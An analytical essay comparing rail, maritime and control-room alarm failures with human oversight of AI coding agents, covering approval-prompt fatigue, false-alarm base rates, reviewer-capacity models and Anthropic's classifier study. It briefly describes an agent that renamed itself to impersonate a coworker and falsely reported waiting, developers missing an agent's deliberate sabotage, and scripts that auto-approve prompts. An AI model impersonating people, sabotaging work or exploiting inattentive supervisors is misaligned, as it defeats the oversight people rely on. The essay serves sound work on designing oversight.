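The GPS receiver chirped briefly when it lost the signal, then showed "DR" for dead reckoning in small letters on its screen. None of the officers noticed for more than 33 hours. They plotted the ship's position every hour, as they should have, but always took it from the GPS receiver. Comparing that position with the one from the ship's working Loran-C receiver, which used radio stations on land, would have exposed the error. The depth sounder could have warned of shallow water, but somebody had set its alarm to zero metres.

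On the second evening, the chief officer expected to pass a buoy at the start of the shipping lanes into Boston. An object appeared on the radar in about the right place, and he took it for that buoy, but it was a different one marking a wreck. The second officer took over at 8 p.m. and never saw the next buoy, but told the captain that he had. Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but didn't change course. At 10:25 p.m. the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

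Complacency explains this much better than the vigilance decrement, which explains little because a fresh officer took over every few hours. The GPS had worked reliably for years, and when the lights and buoys didn't match its positions, the officers trusted the GPS. An alerter would not have helped, since the officers were awake and doing their jobs.

They checked the ship's position many times, but every check relied on the instrument that had failed. A supervisor who follows an agent's progress by reading the agent's own summaries has the same problem.

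### Losing the skill to correct the machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at dealing with faults even when they notice them. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator with the parts they couldn't work out how to automate, along with watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

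To take over, an operator needs skill, which fades without practice, and a sense of what the system has been doing, which people get by running it themselves. Machines tend to fail in unusual situations, so the operator needs more skill than usual just when they are out of practice. The first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they used to run it by hand, but their successors will never have done so. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training. She also pointed out that if a computer is given a decision because it decides better or faster than a person, no person can properly check that decision as it happens.

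Because pilots can miss rare faults while monitoring an autopilot, airlines have them practise in simulators with deliberate faults, according to *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023). The paper cites China Airlines Flight 006, whose crew relied on the autopilot during an engine failure in 1985. The pilot became disoriented and the plane fell 30,000 feet.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the argument to AI agents, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer." They cite experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and who become distant from the code they are supposed to review. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence for lost skill comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. It makes a plausible case that supervisors will get worse, but doesn't establish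 how fast or by how much.

Losing programming skill will matter more for some faults than for others. A developer needs little of it to see that an agent shouldn't delete a customer database. But after delegating all debugging for two years, the same developer may no longer be able to work out why a change to a login system has destroyed user data.

### How much carries over to real work

The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory. In his view, experimenters give people a dull task that they didn't choose and that has no consequences, and then observe them losing interest. Some evidence supports this. In one study of mammogram reading, where a missed cancer could be fatal, radiologists' sensitivity didn't fall as they worked. Experiments also find that people do better when the task is more varied or engaging.

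Hemmerich and colleagues accept that experiments should be more realistic but reject the larger claim. Drivers of partly automated cars get worse at detecting critical events over time, even in realistic conditions, and so do people doing surveillance and military monitoring. Detection also declines over a session of approving AI agents' actions. The decline seems to be real outside the laboratory, but its size varies so much between tasks that Mackworth's 12-point drop doesn't reliably predict the decline in any particular job.

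The low-prevalence effect has better support from studies of real work than the vigilance decrement does. Mammography provides some of the best evidence against the vigilance decrement, and also some of the best evidence that experts miss rare targets. A supervisor who takes regular breaks may therefore avoid the vigilance decrement but still miss rare faults.

It is harder to say whether running more agents makes a supervisor more or less alert. In one experiment, detection fell over time when mental workload was low or high but held up when it was moderate, although a later study didn't replicate this. A second or third agent might relieve the boredom of watching one, but the results with the flight simulator gauges suggest that it would also give the supervisor a reason to stop checking the first.

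## Devices that check whether the operator is awake

Because attention lapses on long watches, many trains and ships have a device that requires regular input from the operator. If the input stops, the device sounds an alarm or applies the brakes. This can deal with an operator who has fallen asleep or collapsed, but not with one who is awake and mistaken, like the officers of the *Royal Majesty*.

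### How the devices work

The simplest device is the dead-man's pedal, which the driver keeps pressed with one foot. If the pressure stops, the brakes come on. But a driver who slumps with a leg on the pedal may still hold it down. *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System* (Rohter and Jacobius, 1990) notes that the pedal also restricts how the driver can sit.

A locomotive alerter has a timer that restarts whenever the driver moves a control or presses a reset button. If the timer runs out, a light flashes, then a whistle sounds, and finally the alerter brakes the train, which is called a penalty brake application.

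The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) set out the timings for one freight locomotive in NTSB's *Collision and Derailment of Norfolk Southern Train 188* (1991). Between 3 and 40 mph, the light starts to flash 60 seconds after the last reset. The whistle starts 10 seconds later and lasts another 10, and the brake valve then takes 7 to 10 seconds to release its air. A driver who does nothing therefore has nearly 90 seconds before the train begins to brake. Above 40 mph, the first wait gets shorter:

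wait in seconds = 2,400 / speed in mph

At 60 mph, the alerter gives its next warning 40 seconds after a reset. Under the formula, this wait shortens as speed rises, so the train travels two-thirds of a mile before the warning at any speed. If the later stages take as long as they do at lower speeds, a train at 60 mph covers more than a mile after a reset before the alerter starts to brake it.

Ships have a slower equivalent, the bridge navigational watch alarm system. Under the International Maritime Organization's standard, the officer on watch must reset it at a set interval of 3 to 12 minutes. If the officer doesn't, a light flashes on the bridge, and an alarm sounds there 15 seconds later. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds where the captain or a backup officer can hear it. A third alarm, normally 90 seconds later, calls other crew members. The system doesn't stop the ship, so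 somebody else has to get to the bridge and work out what is wrong.

### What a reset shows

A reset shows only that the device received an input. The input usually comes from a person conscious enough to move a hand or foot, but that person may not have seen the last signal or understood what it meant.

The alerter that Rohter and Jacobius tested monitored the throttle, brakes, horn and other controls, on the premise that a driver who moves them regularly is alert enough. A collision at Macdona, Texas, shows that this premise can be wrong.

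At about 5 a.m. on 28 June 2004, a freight train passed a yellow signal at 46 mph. The signal meant that the driver had to be ready to stop at the next one, and he later said he would normally have slowed to about 10 mph. Instead he reduced the throttle one notch, sounded the horn three times and reduced the throttle another notch. About 25 seconds later, the train passed a red signal and hit the side of another train. The collision punctured a tank car, and the chlorine gas that escaped killed three people.

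According to the NTSB investigation, the driver had spent only about an hour and a half in bed in the previous 31 hours, apart from some napping on a sofa. He remembered nothing of the trip. He had sounded the horn out of habit, since he always gave three blasts at that curve to warn anyone near the track. The Board concluded that the crew failed to respond to the signals because of fatigue (NTSB, 2006).

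Horn and throttle movements reset an alerter. With the timings above, an alerter would have flashed its light 55 seconds after the last of these movements, but the collision happened after 25 seconds. The driver was too tired to respond to signals but could still carry out parts of his routine, which an alerter can't distinguish from attentive driving.

### Resetting by reflex

A driver might also reset the alerter while asleep. The NTSB suspected this after a collision near Sugar Valley, Georgia, in the early hours of 9 August 1990. The driver of a freight train had pulled into a siding, where he was supposed to stop for an oncoming train. He saw the red signal ahead and called it out to the conductor. The next thing he remembered was seeing the signal again, along with the other train's headlight. He had been awake for about 17 and a half hours. The collision killed the conductor and two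 people on the other train.

The alerter had been working, and the driver said he had reset it about halfway through the siding. The NTSB concluded that he could have reset it again in his sleep. It relied on Donald Tepas, an expert on sleep loss, who had said in testimony about an earlier accident that a sleeping person can recognise a familiar light or sound and respond by reflex. In a dark cab, the alerter's light was bright enough to see through closed eyelids, and the driver only had to touch a switch to reset the timer.

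This is plausible, but Sugar Valley is weak evidence for it. The NTSB inferred the reset from the time since the driver last moved the throttle, about 2,500 feet before the collision. He applied the emergency brake 361 feet before the collision, which at about 27 mph was roughly 55 seconds after he moved the throttle. The alerter's light wasn't due to flash until 60 seconds after the throttle movement, and the alerter wouldn't have applied the brakes until nearly 90 seconds after it. By the report's figures, the driver could have fallen asleep and hit the other train without resetting the alerter.

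The NTSB's proposed remedy was still sensible. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1991), a letter to the US regulator, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), called for research into alerters that require a "cognitive" response (one that takes some thought). The formal recommendation at the end of the letter was vaguer and asked the FRA only to "explore the parameters of an optimum alerter system".

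The FRA paid for design proposals for a cognitive alerter, but a contractor concluded that the market was too small to justify a prototype. In 1999, after another collision, the NTSB asked the FRA to require cognitive alerters on lines without automatic collision protection. It closed that request in 2002 because no such device existed. The NTSB's *Collision of Two CN Freight Trains Anding, Mississippi July 10, 2005* (2007) recounts this history and notes that drivers could still reset every available alerter by reflex or by moving the train's controls.

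Better evidence of reflex responses comes from Italy, although it concerns signal warnings, like those that British drivers cancel, rather than alerters. *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs* (Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of a driver who missed a stop signal despite a warning that drivers must acknowledge by pressing a button. Many experienced drivers kept a finger on the button so that they could silence the warning as soon as it started, and many pressed it without looking at the display that explained the warning. The researchers blamed the system because its warnings were typically uninformative and inaccurate.

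### When a machine resets the alerter

American trains approaching a road crossing sound two long horn blasts, a short one and another long one. Many locomotives have a horn sequencer that repeats this pattern automatically once the driver starts it. On one series of 40 Union Pacific locomotives, the manufacturer had wired the sequencer so that every blast reset the alerter.

At about 2:28 a.m. on 17 August 2014, a Union Pacific freight train passed a red signal at Hoxie, Arkansas, and hit another train head-on, killing two crew members. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) reconstructs the last five minutes. The driver started the horn sequencer 4 minutes and 53 seconds before the collision, and it ran for just over four minutes. He moved the throttle once in that time but did nothing after passing the signal that warned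 him to prepare to stop.

Without the automatic resets, the alerter could have sounded during two separate intervals while the sequencer was running, and braked the train if nobody responded. When the driver switched the sequencer off, less than 50 seconds remained, and at 45 mph the alerter needed 53 seconds to give a warning.

The FRA could not determine whether a warning would have prevented the collision. The crash had destroyed the leading locomotive's recorder, so the FRA also couldn't rule out that the driver had been resetting the alerter by hand. The NTSB later found that the sequencer had prevented the alerter from operating. US rules already banned this kind of automatic reset on new locomotives, but older ones had until 2017 to comply.

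The wiring at Hoxie was a design mistake, but drivers have also disabled alerters on purpose. According to the NTSB's Sugar Valley report, drivers often tampered with earlier types, which were intrusive or interfered with their work. Rohter and Jacobius describe one that reset whenever it sensed the driver's touch. Drivers could defeat it by occasionally making an electrical short to the seat.

### The case for alerters

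The NTSB was more optimistic about alerters after a collision at Anding, Mississippi. At 4:15 a.m. on 10 July 2005, a freight train passed a yellow signal and then a red one at an average of 45 mph, and hit another train head-on. All four crew members on the two trains died. The driver and conductor of the first train had been sleeping about five and a half hours a night, and their locomotive had no alerter.

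They had about four minutes to respond, from when the yellow signal came into view until they passed the red one. The NTSB calculated that an alerter would have activated four or five times in that time. It thought the driver would have been unlikely to reset the device that often by reflex without becoming more aware, and concluded that an alerter "may have prevented the collision".

Repeated alarms should help. Suppose a sleepy driver has a 50% chance of resetting any one alarm without waking up. If the alarms are independent, the driver will sleep through four in a row only 6% of the time. If the chance is 80%, that rises to 41%. The 50% and 80% are invented, because the NTSB had no measurements. The alarms probably aren't independent, since someone who has reset one in their sleep is more likely to do it again, so the risk is probably higher than these results.

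The NTSB's estimate of four or five alarms also assumes that the driver wasn't touching the controls. Nobody knows whether that was true, because the collision and fire destroyed the train's event recorders. If the driver was sounding the horn and adjusting the throttle, as the driver did at Macdona, an alerter would have gone off less often or not at all.

Even so, unlike an ordinary alarm, an alerter stops the train if the driver is unconscious and doesn't respond. A second person in the cab may not stop it, and the conductors at Anding, Sugar Valley and Macdona didn't.

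### Looking for habituation in a simulator

Habituation is a weakening response to a signal that is repeated and rarely matters. To look for it, Ozdemir and colleagues put nine experienced drivers in a full-size locomotive simulator for 4 to 6 hours each. They treated the first driver's session as a trial run and analysed the other eight.

If drivers were getting used to the alerter, they should have taken longer and longer to reset it, and an unfamiliar sound should have made them respond as quickly as they had at first. The researchers therefore played new tones at intervals along the route and compared each driver's last response to the alerter before a tone with the first response after it.

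The drivers pressed the alerter button 288 times and never let the alerter brake the train. They took an average of 3.52 seconds to respond just before a new tone was introduced and 3.75 seconds just after. This difference was small enough to be due to chance, and habituation would have made them slower before the new tone than after it.

This is some evidence that drivers don't stop responding to an alerter within a few hours, but eight people are too few to show much about drivers in general. If 31% of all drivers habituated, a random sample of eight would include none of them about one time in 20, so even a perfect test could find no habituation. The individual results were also mixed. Two drivers were about a second slower before the new tones than after them, as habituation would predict, while two others were more than a second faster.

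Ozdemir and colleagues also note that the experimenter's laptop accidentally played up to 13 more unfamiliar tones per session, which may have prevented habituation. They add that the drivers were probably more attentive than usual because they were on an unfamiliar route with researchers watching them. Rohter and Jacobius had a similar difficulty with their simulator. They set up possible head-on collisions to test emergency braking, but their 16 drivers always approached at a suitable speed, so the danger never surprised anyone.

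A larger problem is that the study measured how quickly drivers pressed the button, which they can do by reflex. The Italian drivers who kept a finger on the button would have done well on this test. The simulator's alerter also began with a silent five-second countdown on a screen, and the average response came before the alerter made any sound. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about habituation to the sound, and none about whether the drivers knew what the next signal required.

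Ozdemir and colleagues recommend repeating the work on real locomotives, with drivers on their regular routes. Another approach is to monitor the driver directly. The Federal Railroad Administration (2026) sponsored simulator tests of such systems between 2022 and 2024, and considers them promising but in need of refinement. They might detect a driver who is moving the controls while half asleep, but an awake driver can still misread a signal.

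### Watch alarms that nobody turns on

A ship's watch alarm can fail simply because the crew leaves it off. The cargo ship *Lysblink Seaways* ran aground at full speed on the west coast of Scotland in February 2015. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that the officer on watch, alone on the bridge, had become inattentive after drinking alcohol. The ship had a watch alarm that could have alerted the captain, but nobody had switched it on.

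The radar had its own alarm, which sounded every six minutes and which the officer could reset without leaving his chair. He was conscious enough to reset it, but he didn't notice that the ship had missed a turn. The watch alarm might not have helped much either if he had kept resetting it the same way.

### Approval clicks

When a supervisor approves an AI agent's action, the click is like resetting an alerter, in that it shows they were present but not that they judged the action. The log looks the same whether they studied the command or clicked while reading another agent's output. A company that counts approvals as evidence of human oversight relies on the same premise as the alerter that Rohter and Jacobius tested.

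Sometimes the click doesn't even show that anyone was there. A developer tired of routine prompts can write a script to accept them, which then responds in the person's place, as the horn sequencer did at Hoxie. The script may be a reasonable convenience, but its approvals shouldn't count as human checks. The agent's software could record them separately, much as US rules now require a driver's own action to reset an alerter.

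Approval prompts already make an agent wait for an absent supervisor. Agents that run without prompts could use something like an alerter that pauses them when the supervisor has done nothing for a while. The railway formula suggests basing the limit on work done instead of time elapsed, because a faster agent can do more while unattended. A limit of 200 actions would pause an agent that takes 100 actions a minute after 2 minutes, and one that takes 10 actions a minute after 20 minutes.

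Pausing the agents unless the supervisor clicks a button would limit how much they can do while nobody is there, but the supervisor could click by reflex. Having the supervisor name the database a command would delete would make it harder to respond without thinking. It would also take longer, and people could learn to copy the name from the screen. Planted test faults are a better check of attention, because the supervisor has to find something wrong to pass.

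## Alarms that call the supervisor

A supervisor with a reliable alarm could do other work until it sounded. But dangerous actions are rare, so even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms, and people tend to stop answering alarms that are usually false.

### Why a good detector raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a group of agents takes 10,000 actions an hour, which is about 17 agents taking ten actions a minute each. One action in 10,000 is a fault. A detector flags 83% of faults and 0.4% of harmless actions, which are error rates that Anthropic has published for the classifier that screens actions in Claude Code. In an average hour:

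true alarms = 1 × 0.83 = 0.83

false alarms = 9,999 × 0.004 = 40

Only 0.83 of the 40.8 alarms are real, or about 2%. In general, if b is the base rate, h the share of faults flagged and f the share of harmless actions flagged:

share of alarms that are real = bh / (bh + (1 − b)f)

The table applies this formula to the same detector at different base rates.

| Base rate of faults | True alarms per 10,000 actions | False alarms per 10,000 actions | Share of alarms that are real |
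|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.83 | 40 | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.083 | 40 | 0.2% |

Fault rates in the coding sessions that Tang and colleagues collected cover this whole range, from about one action in 75 for visible faults of any kind to one in 110,000 for those that caused hard-to-reverse damage. If the detector had the same error rates for both, its alarms would usually be right for faults of any kind but almost always wrong for the hard-to-reverse ones.

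Catching more faults would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. Even if the detector flagged every fault, only 2.4% of its alarms would be real. For half of them to be real, it would have to flag only one harmless action in 12,000 instead of one in 250.

Even so, a flagged action is about 200 times as likely to be a fault as an average one. A supervisor who checked every alarm properly would catch 83% of the faults by looking at 0.4% of the actions. This would take 20 minutes of every hour at 30 seconds per alarm, but an impossible 82 minutes at 2 minutes per alarm.

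### How people respond to unreliable alarms

In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people a task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90% of the participants answered roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be real, which psychologists call probability matching. If half the alarms were real, they answered about half. Most of the others answered either all the alarms or none.

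Probability matching is usually a poor strategy. In the example, a supervisor has to check about 49 alarms to find a real one, which takes 25 minutes at 30 seconds each. The supervisor should check every alarm if catching a fault saves more than 25 minutes of trouble, and none if it saves less. Someone who used probability matching would answer a random 2% of the alarms, so they would still be interrupted sometimes but would respond to a real alarm only once every 60 hours.

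The alarms in the experiment were far more reliable than 2%, so nobody knows whether people would match a figure that low. A supervisor can also usually see the command that set off the alarm, and may recognise an obvious danger. But they have to read the command first, and people who rarely find faults become more reluctant to call something a fault.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades, because one operator may be responsible for thousands of sensors. The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, publishes EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. It gives these benchmarks for the average alarm rate per operator when the plant is running normally.

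| Average alarm rate | Assessment in EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

The American standard, ISA-18.2, similarly treats about six alarms an hour as acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage.

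The detector in the example raises an alarm every 88 seconds, or about 41 an hour, which is well above both limits. The supervisor could run about five of the 17 agents without exceeding 12 alarms an hour, and only two without exceeding six. These limits are rules of thumb from industry, and an alarm about an agent may take more or less time to handle than one about a boiler. But the limits suggest that false alarms could restrict the number of agents as much as the time needed to instruct them does.

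Ordinary notifications add to the load. Six agents that each stop every 12 minutes produce 30 notifications an hour, even if no detector flags anything. ISA-18.2 uses "alarm" only for a condition that requires a timely response from the operator. By that definition, a message that an agent has finished isn't an alarm, and it shouldn't look or sound like one.

### The Washington Metro collision

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and 52 went to hospital. The NTSB's investigation report, *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), describes a control room where alarms about lost trains had become routine.

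The Metro located its trains with track circuits, which are sections of track with an electrical signal running through the rails. A train's wheels divert the signal, so when the signal stops reaching the receiver, the control system treats the section as occupied and slows or stops any train behind. On 17 June, a crew replaced a part of one 738-foot circuit and turned up its transmitter to make it work. At the higher power, an existing electrical defect produced a false signal strong enough to register as the real one. For the next five days, the circuit showed as empty almost every time a train passed over it.

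A train that disappeared this way lost its speed command and began to brake, but it could normally coast into the next circuit and reappear. On 22 June, congestion had slowed one train to about 25 mph, and it stopped with its whole length inside the faulty circuit. The control system then registered clear track and commanded the train behind to accelerate to 55 mph. That train's driver had just announced that there was a train ahead, but she couldn't see it around a curve. She applied the emergency brake when the stopped train came into view, but it was too late to stop.

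The faulty circuit had been setting off alarms in the control centre, but the centre received about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week. Of these, 5,000 were for empty track that showed as occupied and 3,000 were for occupied track that showed as empty. This averages 48 an hour, close to the 41 in the example, although the Metro divided them among three control desks.

The Metro had classed these alarms as minor because they were so common. If nobody acknowledged one within a minute, the computer acknowledged and deleted it, and the circuit's symbol on the screen went back to normal. The software also removed a train from the screen, without any alarm, if all the track beneath it showed as empty for 30 seconds. This was meant to clear "ghost trains" created by faulty circuits, of which there were more than 1,000 a week, but it could also have removed a real train that the circuits had lost.

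The NTSB concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and that nobody could have expected the controllers to prevent the collision. This seems right for the final minute, since the screens weren't designed to give collision warnings in time. In the five days before the collision, an alert controller might have asked for a repair, but the Metro hadn't told controllers to act on these alarms.

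Other staff had also become used to the faults. Train drivers didn't report the circuit because they often lost their speed commands briefly, according to the NTSB findings quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *US Safety Board Determines DC Metro Crash Was Failure*. The crew that replaced the part left the circuit flickering between occupied and empty, and their report became one of ten open repair orders on the line. Technicians noticed the flickering the next day but only wrote it in a logbook, partly because the circuit had passed their test. They had tested it at a single point, and the circuit could detect a train at one end but not in the middle. The Metro had introduced a better test after two near-collisions in 2005, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about it.

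About 100 of the Metro's 3,000 circuits caused more than half of the alarms. By repairing those circuits, the Metro could have removed these alarms and made the rest easier to take seriously. False alarms about agents may also come mostly from a few sources, such as a badly written rule, and fixing those would help more than telling the supervisor to pay attention.

### The frigate *Helge Ingstad*

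In Washington, the real alarms were lost among thousands of others. When the Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* collided with an oil tanker in 2018, two systems that could have warned the crew raised no alarm because nobody had set them to track the tanker.

Early on 8 November, the frigate was sailing south through the Hjeltefjord, near Bergen, at about 17 knots. Most ships continuously broadcast their name, course and speed by radio, but the frigate had its transmitter off, as had become common for Norwegian warships. So one of its officers phoned the local traffic centre at 2:38 a.m. to say it was about to enter the area.

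According to Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Part One Report on the Collision on 8 November 2018* (2019), the operator at the centre logged the call and saw a radar echo that was probably the frigate. Normally he would then have plotted the echo, which makes the software track a ship and display its course and speed, but he forgot.

At 3:45, the pilot of the tanker *Sola TS* reported that the ship was leaving an oil terminal further down the fjord. The operator zoomed in on the terminal to check that the tanker had room to turn. The frigate was nearly six nautical miles to the north, off the edge of the screen, and the operator left the screen zoomed in.

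| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:58:03 | The tanker's pilot asks the centre which ship is approaching |
| 3:58:30 | The operator replies that he has no information about it |
| 3:58:54 | The operator plots the echo and sees that the ships are on course to collide |
| 3:59:47 | The operator remembers the phone call and suggests that it may be the *Helge Ingstad* |
| 4:01:15 | The ships collide |

The collision tore open the frigate's side and injured seven of its crew, and the ship later sank.

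The operator wasn't overloaded, since only a handful of ships were nearby, but he was on his first night shift after a long break and had been awake since the previous morning. The centre's software could plot silent ships automatically and raise an alarm about them, but the centre didn't use this function, which another traffic centre had tested and found poorly suited to the work. Operators therefore had to remember to plot each silent ship themselves.

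The frigate had its own collision alarm, which also covered only the ships that its crew had chosen to track. The officers saw the tanker's bright deck lights but took them for something stationary near the shore, so they didn't track it. The system raised alarms about four other ships but none about the tanker, so it didn't alert the officers to their mistake.

A supervisor who chooses which agents or folders an alarm covers can make the same mistake. They will probably leave out the ones they trust, then take the lack of alarms as a sign that nothing is wrong there.

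An earlier alarm might have saved the frigate, but only if it had also shown where the danger was. A simulation showed that the frigate could have avoided the tanker by turning hard to starboard as late as 38 seconds before the collision. About a minute before the collision, the tanker's pilot radioed the frigate to turn to starboard at once, but he didn't say he was calling from the ship with the bright lights. The officer on the frigate thought the call came from one of three other ships, and refused to turn towards what he believed was a fixed object.

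### Warnings that come late or change nothing

AI agents can also flag problems that never get fixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. An AI model read each run and recorded where the first error occurred, whether anything flagged it and what happened next. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong, but the system never corrected the error.

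Flags may still be useful. The sample contains only failed runs, and a run in which a flag led to a successful repair would probably have been left out. The first error typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the failure became visible only after another two-thirds of the run. An alarm triggered by visible failure will therefore often call the supervisor after most of the work has been built on a mistake.

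Some faults may never cause visible trouble. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An alarm that detects crashes or error messages would not have gone off, because the agent appeared only to be waiting.

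### When asking a person more often makes things worse

One response to missed faults is to make the detector more cautious, so that it sends more actions to the supervisor. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a supervisor who tires, and finds that escalating everything lets more dangerous actions through than escalating somewhat less. If the supervisor never tired, escalating more would take more time but could only make the system safer.

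The model uses 125 possible actions by a coding agent, which Turan selected for difficulty and labelled by hand. They include disguised deletion commands and harmless commands that look alarming. He judged 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 bad enough to block. A guard that combines fixed rules with an AI model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a reviewer.

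Turan first assumes a perfect reviewer. He counts allowing an action that should be blocked as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to escalate almost everything, because the guard can't reliably separate dangerous actions from safe ones.

He then assumes that the reviewer is perfect only up to some number of reviews, called the capacity C, and gets worse after that. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at review number n is:

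reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 50 reviews. Reliability then falls by two percentage points per review, to 60% at the 70th review and 20% from the 90th onward. Harmless actions sent for review use up some of these reviews, so the decline starts sooner. But if the guard escalates too few actions, it lets dangerous ones through, so the safest policy is between escalating too few and too many.

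| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 50, escalating everything lets through about 32 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with 18 at the safest setting.

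However, the reviewers are simulated and the fatigue curve is assumed, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. If the dangerous actions were spread evenly through the 125, the formula alone would predict that a reviewer with a capacity of 50 misses 36% of them when everything is escalated, close to the 39% in the table. The table therefore shows what would happen if people tired in this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

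The assumed curve is too generous to a fresh reviewer, who never misses anything in the model, whereas Anthropic's paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. It also assumes that a reviewer never recovers, which is too harsh because Mackworth's observers did better after a half-hour break. A capacity of 50 therefore can't be read as 50 reviews an hour or 50 a day. The safest shares in the table don't apply to ordinary work, because two-thirds of Turan's actions are dangerous, whereas very few of an agent's usual actions are.

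The general argument is still plausible. A supervisor who spends attention on a harmless action has less for the next one, so a cautious detector can make the supervisor less reliable. How much this matters depends on how quickly people tire, which would have to be measured with real reviewers.

What counts as a false alarm also depends on the reviewer. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in the role of three reviewers. The pragmatic one judged 87 safe, while the cautious one judged only 45 safe. Overall agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less, but a detector that suits one supervisor could give another many alarms they consider pointless.

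The guard in the model can only let an action run or send it to the reviewer. If it could also block the most clearly dangerous actions, stopping them would no longer depend on how tired the reviewer was.

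## Approving agents' actions one at a time

An approval prompt should make a dangerous command easy to catch, because the agent has stopped, the command is on the screen and nobody has to hurry. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default setting in Claude Code. This mode replaces most approval prompts with an action classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each proposed action. Before making the change, Anthropic tested how often people catch dangerous commands at approval prompts.

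### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

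The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers refused only six that it allowed. Both rejected 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
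| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's prompts, so testers who had already answered 50 prompts refused clearly dangerous commands only slightly more often than users refuse commands in general.

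This looks like the vigilance decrement, but it may partly reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

For the same reason, nobody can tell from the 13.6% how much individual testers differ. Every tester might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or one tester in seven might read every prompt while the rest read none. In the second case, a company could catch more dangerous commands by choosing its supervisors carefully.

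### Adding a person to the classifier

If a person and the classifier both check every command, and either can stop it, the person adds little protection. The testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, which cuts the share getting through from 11.0% to 10.4%.

The testers also tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They refused 15% of the commands it blocked but only 5% of the ones it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 it allowed. A shortfall that large would rarely happen by chance, although the evidence is weaker if many testers saw the same few commands. Presumably some commands are harder for both people and AI models to recognize as dangerous.

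It matters much more who makes the final decision. The table uses the same counts to compare four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Dangerous commands let through, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| A person decides alone | 910 (86.4%) |
| The classifier decides alone | 116 (11.0%) |
| Either one can stop the command | 110 (10.4%) |
| The classifier flags commands and a person decides on those | 916 (87.0%) |

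The last row is based on the assumption that people check a flagged command no more carefully than any other. This is too pessimistic, because a warning would make some of them look harder. But warnings don't work reliably. In *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026), a study of more than 100 developers, 94% did not notice an AI agent's deliberate sabotage, and 56% of those with a safety monitor accepted the sabotage despite the monitor's warnings.

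Claude Code's auto mode switches back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. A session with that many blocks probably contains more dangerous commands than most, so it's a bad time to rely on a person who approves nearly everything.

### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had a commercial reason to want this result. In its announcement, it also tells customers that auto mode users on business plans produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). An outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, which makes a biased count less likely, but a company can still favour its product by choosing which commands to test and which results to publish.

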